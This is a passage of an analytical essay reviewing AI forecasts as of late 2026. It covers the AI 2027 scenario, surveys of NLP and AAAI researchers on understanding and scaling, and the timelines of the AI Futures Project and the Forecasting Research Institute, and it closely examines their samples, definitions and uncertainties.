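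The results behind that average vary widely. The newsletter Second Thoughts points out that AI sped up developers' own work by only 17% as much as the scenario had predicted, while AI companies' revenue reached 80% of the predicted level. Revenue then overtook the forecast. The scenario predicted that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, and Todd puts Anthropic's actual figure at about $65 billion.

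Kokotajlo also wrote a forecast in 2021, "What 2026 Looks Like". Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* says it reads like a "somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history" of the following years. The blog's author, Scott Alexander, helped write *AI 2027*, so he isn't a neutral judge. Kokotajlo also became well known partly because his forecast turned out well, and many people who made worse forecasts in 2021 are now forgotten.

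### Ability and effects

Forecasters sometimes underestimate what machines can do and overestimate how quickly this changes people's work. The errors about mathematics and radiologists fit that pattern, as do Altman's prediction about agents and the 17% figure for developers' work.

Other cases don't fit. Musk predicted that ability would improve much faster than it did, and models did worse than expected on Steinhardt's test with altered pictures. Forecasters have also underestimated how much people would use AI. Todd reports that most of them expected AI to assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, when the actual share was 5.7%. Todd also reports that superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined revenue of $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, a level the companies passed in July. But most forecasters correctly expected no large effects on economic output or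 employment by now.

The errors may therefore depend on the kind of effect being forecast. People can buy an AI service within minutes, so revenue can rise soon after AI improves. Replacing an occupation or changing how a court decides takes much longer, and forecasts have more often predicted such changes too early. These figures don't measure whether people make better decisions, and hardly any of the forecasts addressed that question.

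These cases are not a random sample, so counting them would not give a reliable error rate. AI Forecast Ledger collects the most prominent predictions, which are likely to be extreme. Researchers design tests around tasks that models still fail, so the scores have a lot of room to rise. The deadlines also introduce a bias. In 2026, a prediction that AI will need until 2054 to solve a famous problem can be proved wrong only if AI has already solved it, whereas a prediction for 2025 that was too optimistic had already failed by the end of that year. Long-range forecasts that may prove too optimistic are mostly still open.

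### What researchers believe about understanding and scale

In May and June 2022, Michael, Holtzman and colleagues (2022) surveyed researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the study of programs that handle human language, for *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?*. They asked whether some generative model trained only on text "could understand natural language in some non-trivial sense", given enough data and computing power. Of those who took a side, 51% agreed. The share rose to 67% when the model could also learn from images, sensors or similar data, so a fair number of researchers seem to share Harnad's view that words need a connection to something other than words.

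The survey did not define "understand", and respondents were told to use the word as they thought the field should. Two researchers who expected the same abilities from future models could therefore give opposite answers. Only 36% agreed that text-only tests can in principle measure how well a model understands language, so some respondents must have thought that a model can learn to understand language from text but that its understanding can't be measured through text alone.

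The result also depends on who responded. Michael and colleagues report on 327 people who had published at least two papers in the field's main venues in three years, about 5% of everyone who qualified. Americans made up 58% of them, compared with 35% of the field's professional association. In the US, 61% of respondents agreed with the statement about text, compared with 31% in Europe. A sample drawn equally from the two regions would have shown 46% agreement instead of a narrow majority. By Meng's formula, when 5% of a population responds, a correlation of only 0.05 between agreeing and taking part would change the result by about 11 percentage points.

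The same researchers were much more doubtful about scale alone. Only 17% agreed that scaling up existing techniques would be enough to solve practically any important problem in their field this century. They had expected 47% to agree, the survey's largest misjudgement of colleagues' views. Later progress hasn't proved the other 83% wrong, because developers have combined scale with new forms of reinforcement learning, and it is debatable whether these count as existing techniques.

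A later survey had a similar result. For its report on the future of AI research, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI, 2025) surveyed AI researchers about artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly meaning AI that can do most of the mental work people do. *Teun van der Weij's Shortform* reports that 76% thought scaling current approaches was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to achieve AGI. It gives the number of respondents as 475, of whom 67% were academics and 19% worked in companies.

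That figure may be based on answers from far fewer than 475 people, since respondents could choose which themes to answer. Only 36% answered the questions for the chapter *AI Perception vs. Reality*. If the same share answered those on AGI, 76% would be about 130 people out of 170. The question also covered all current approaches to AI, so doubts about unsupervised learning can't be separated from doubts about the other approaches. The survey also came before the mathematical results of 2026, which might have changed some answers.

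Expert opinion can change quickly. Grace and colleagues' survey gave a date of 2047, 13 years earlier than a similar survey had given the year before. A panel run by the Forecasting Research Institute has raised its expectations more slowly. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that about three quarters of the participants who answered twice, nine months apart, changed their estimate of AI's importance in 2040 by no more than one point on a ten-point scale.

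Of the experts on the same panel, 58.3% expect AI to make people in the US better at making difficult decisions over the next 20 years. Among the general public, 36.9% expect people to become better at this and 39% expect them to become worse. The experts may know more about AI, but not necessarily about how courts, clinics and families will use it.

### Timelines in late 2026

Current forecasts of very capable AI range from next year to the second half of the century. The detailed forecasts with the earliest dates come from the AI Futures Project. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (10 November 2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" to arrive in 2027. By this they mean, roughly, AI so capable that a company would rather keep it and dismiss all its human researchers than have the world's best human researchers and no AI. They give a 35% to 65% chance that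 AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development by much.

Their main evidence is a METR report on Anthropic. 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news article, says that METR spent 11 weeks studying the company's internal data and interviewing its staff. METR estimated that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, measured on a combined set of tests, and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the speedup. AI would then make progress $1 + 0.8 \times 0.9 = 1.72$ times as fast, close to the 1.7 that the AI Futures Project uses.

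This number is quite uncertain. Under other assumptions about the difficulty of the tests, METR's estimate of the overall speedup ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. If AI accounts for the same 80% of the speedup, it would make progress between 1.08 and 2.5 times as fast. METR called the 80% a guess. It also removed from the public report the evidence for its view that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the change.

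Lifland and colleagues checked their forecast with several simpler methods. Two of them gave a date in the second half of 2027: extrapolating the recent rise in models' ability to choose good experiments, and extrapolating Anthropic's figures on how much of its research is automated. Extrapolating staff estimates of how much AI speeds up their work gave mid-2028. The methods agree fairly well, but several use data from the same company, so they could share an error.

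The Forecasting Research Institute's panel expects much slower progress. It defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms 90% of human professionals on at least 90% of the useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times their cost. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that such a system exists. Assuming they do, the median forecast for the date of that agreement was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters.

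| | AI Futures Project | Experts on the institute's panel |
|---|---|---|
| Date of forecast | November 2026 | April–May 2026 |
| Level of ability | Better than top experts at virtually all tasks | Better than 90% of professionals at 90% or more of tasks |
| Other conditions | No substantial deliberate slowdown | On sale, limited cost, agreement by most of the panel |
| Forecast | 35–65% before 2028 | 80% before 2100, with a median of 2050 if it happens |

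The panel's answers imply an overall chance of AGI of about 40% by 2050 (80% times one half) and about 20% by 2039 (80% times the conditional chance of 25%), so 2050 is not the date by which the panel considers AGI more likely than not. These figures are rough because they combine the medians of separate questions.

The definitions explain only part of the gap. Requiring an affordable product and agreement from a majority of the panel could add some years. But the AI Futures Project requires a higher level of ability, which should make its date later. The assumption about a slowdown also matters, since a government or company could delay AI by pausing development, even if faster progress were technically possible. The largest disagreement seems to be about whether AI will speed up its own development enough to fit a few more years of ordinary progress into months.

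Part of the gap may also have closed since the panel answered. Its survey ended in May, before the autumn's results in mathematics and before METR published its report. The median expert expected METR's 80% time horizon to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. Before the survey closed, a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model had already reached 3 hours and 6 minutes.

Others have since changed their forecasts to earlier dates. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano considers an AI takeover possible within 6 to 12 months and that the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030, though many sceptics remain.

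The AI Futures Project has often changed its forecast dates. According to its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median date for automating programming moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in about three months. In August, even his version of the group's model gave less than a 4% chance of the speedup that the group now believes occurred by November. After an error that large, the model may need more than new parameter values, and Lifland and colleagues reached no firm conclusion about why it was wrong.

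In the institute's 2022 tournament, participants' accuracy on short-term questions had practically no correlation with their views on long-term risks, so recent accuracy is a weak reason to give someone's long-term views more weight. The panel's underestimates of progress on tests are a good reason to expect its next forecasts about tests to be too slow as well, but weak evidence about whether 2050 is too late.
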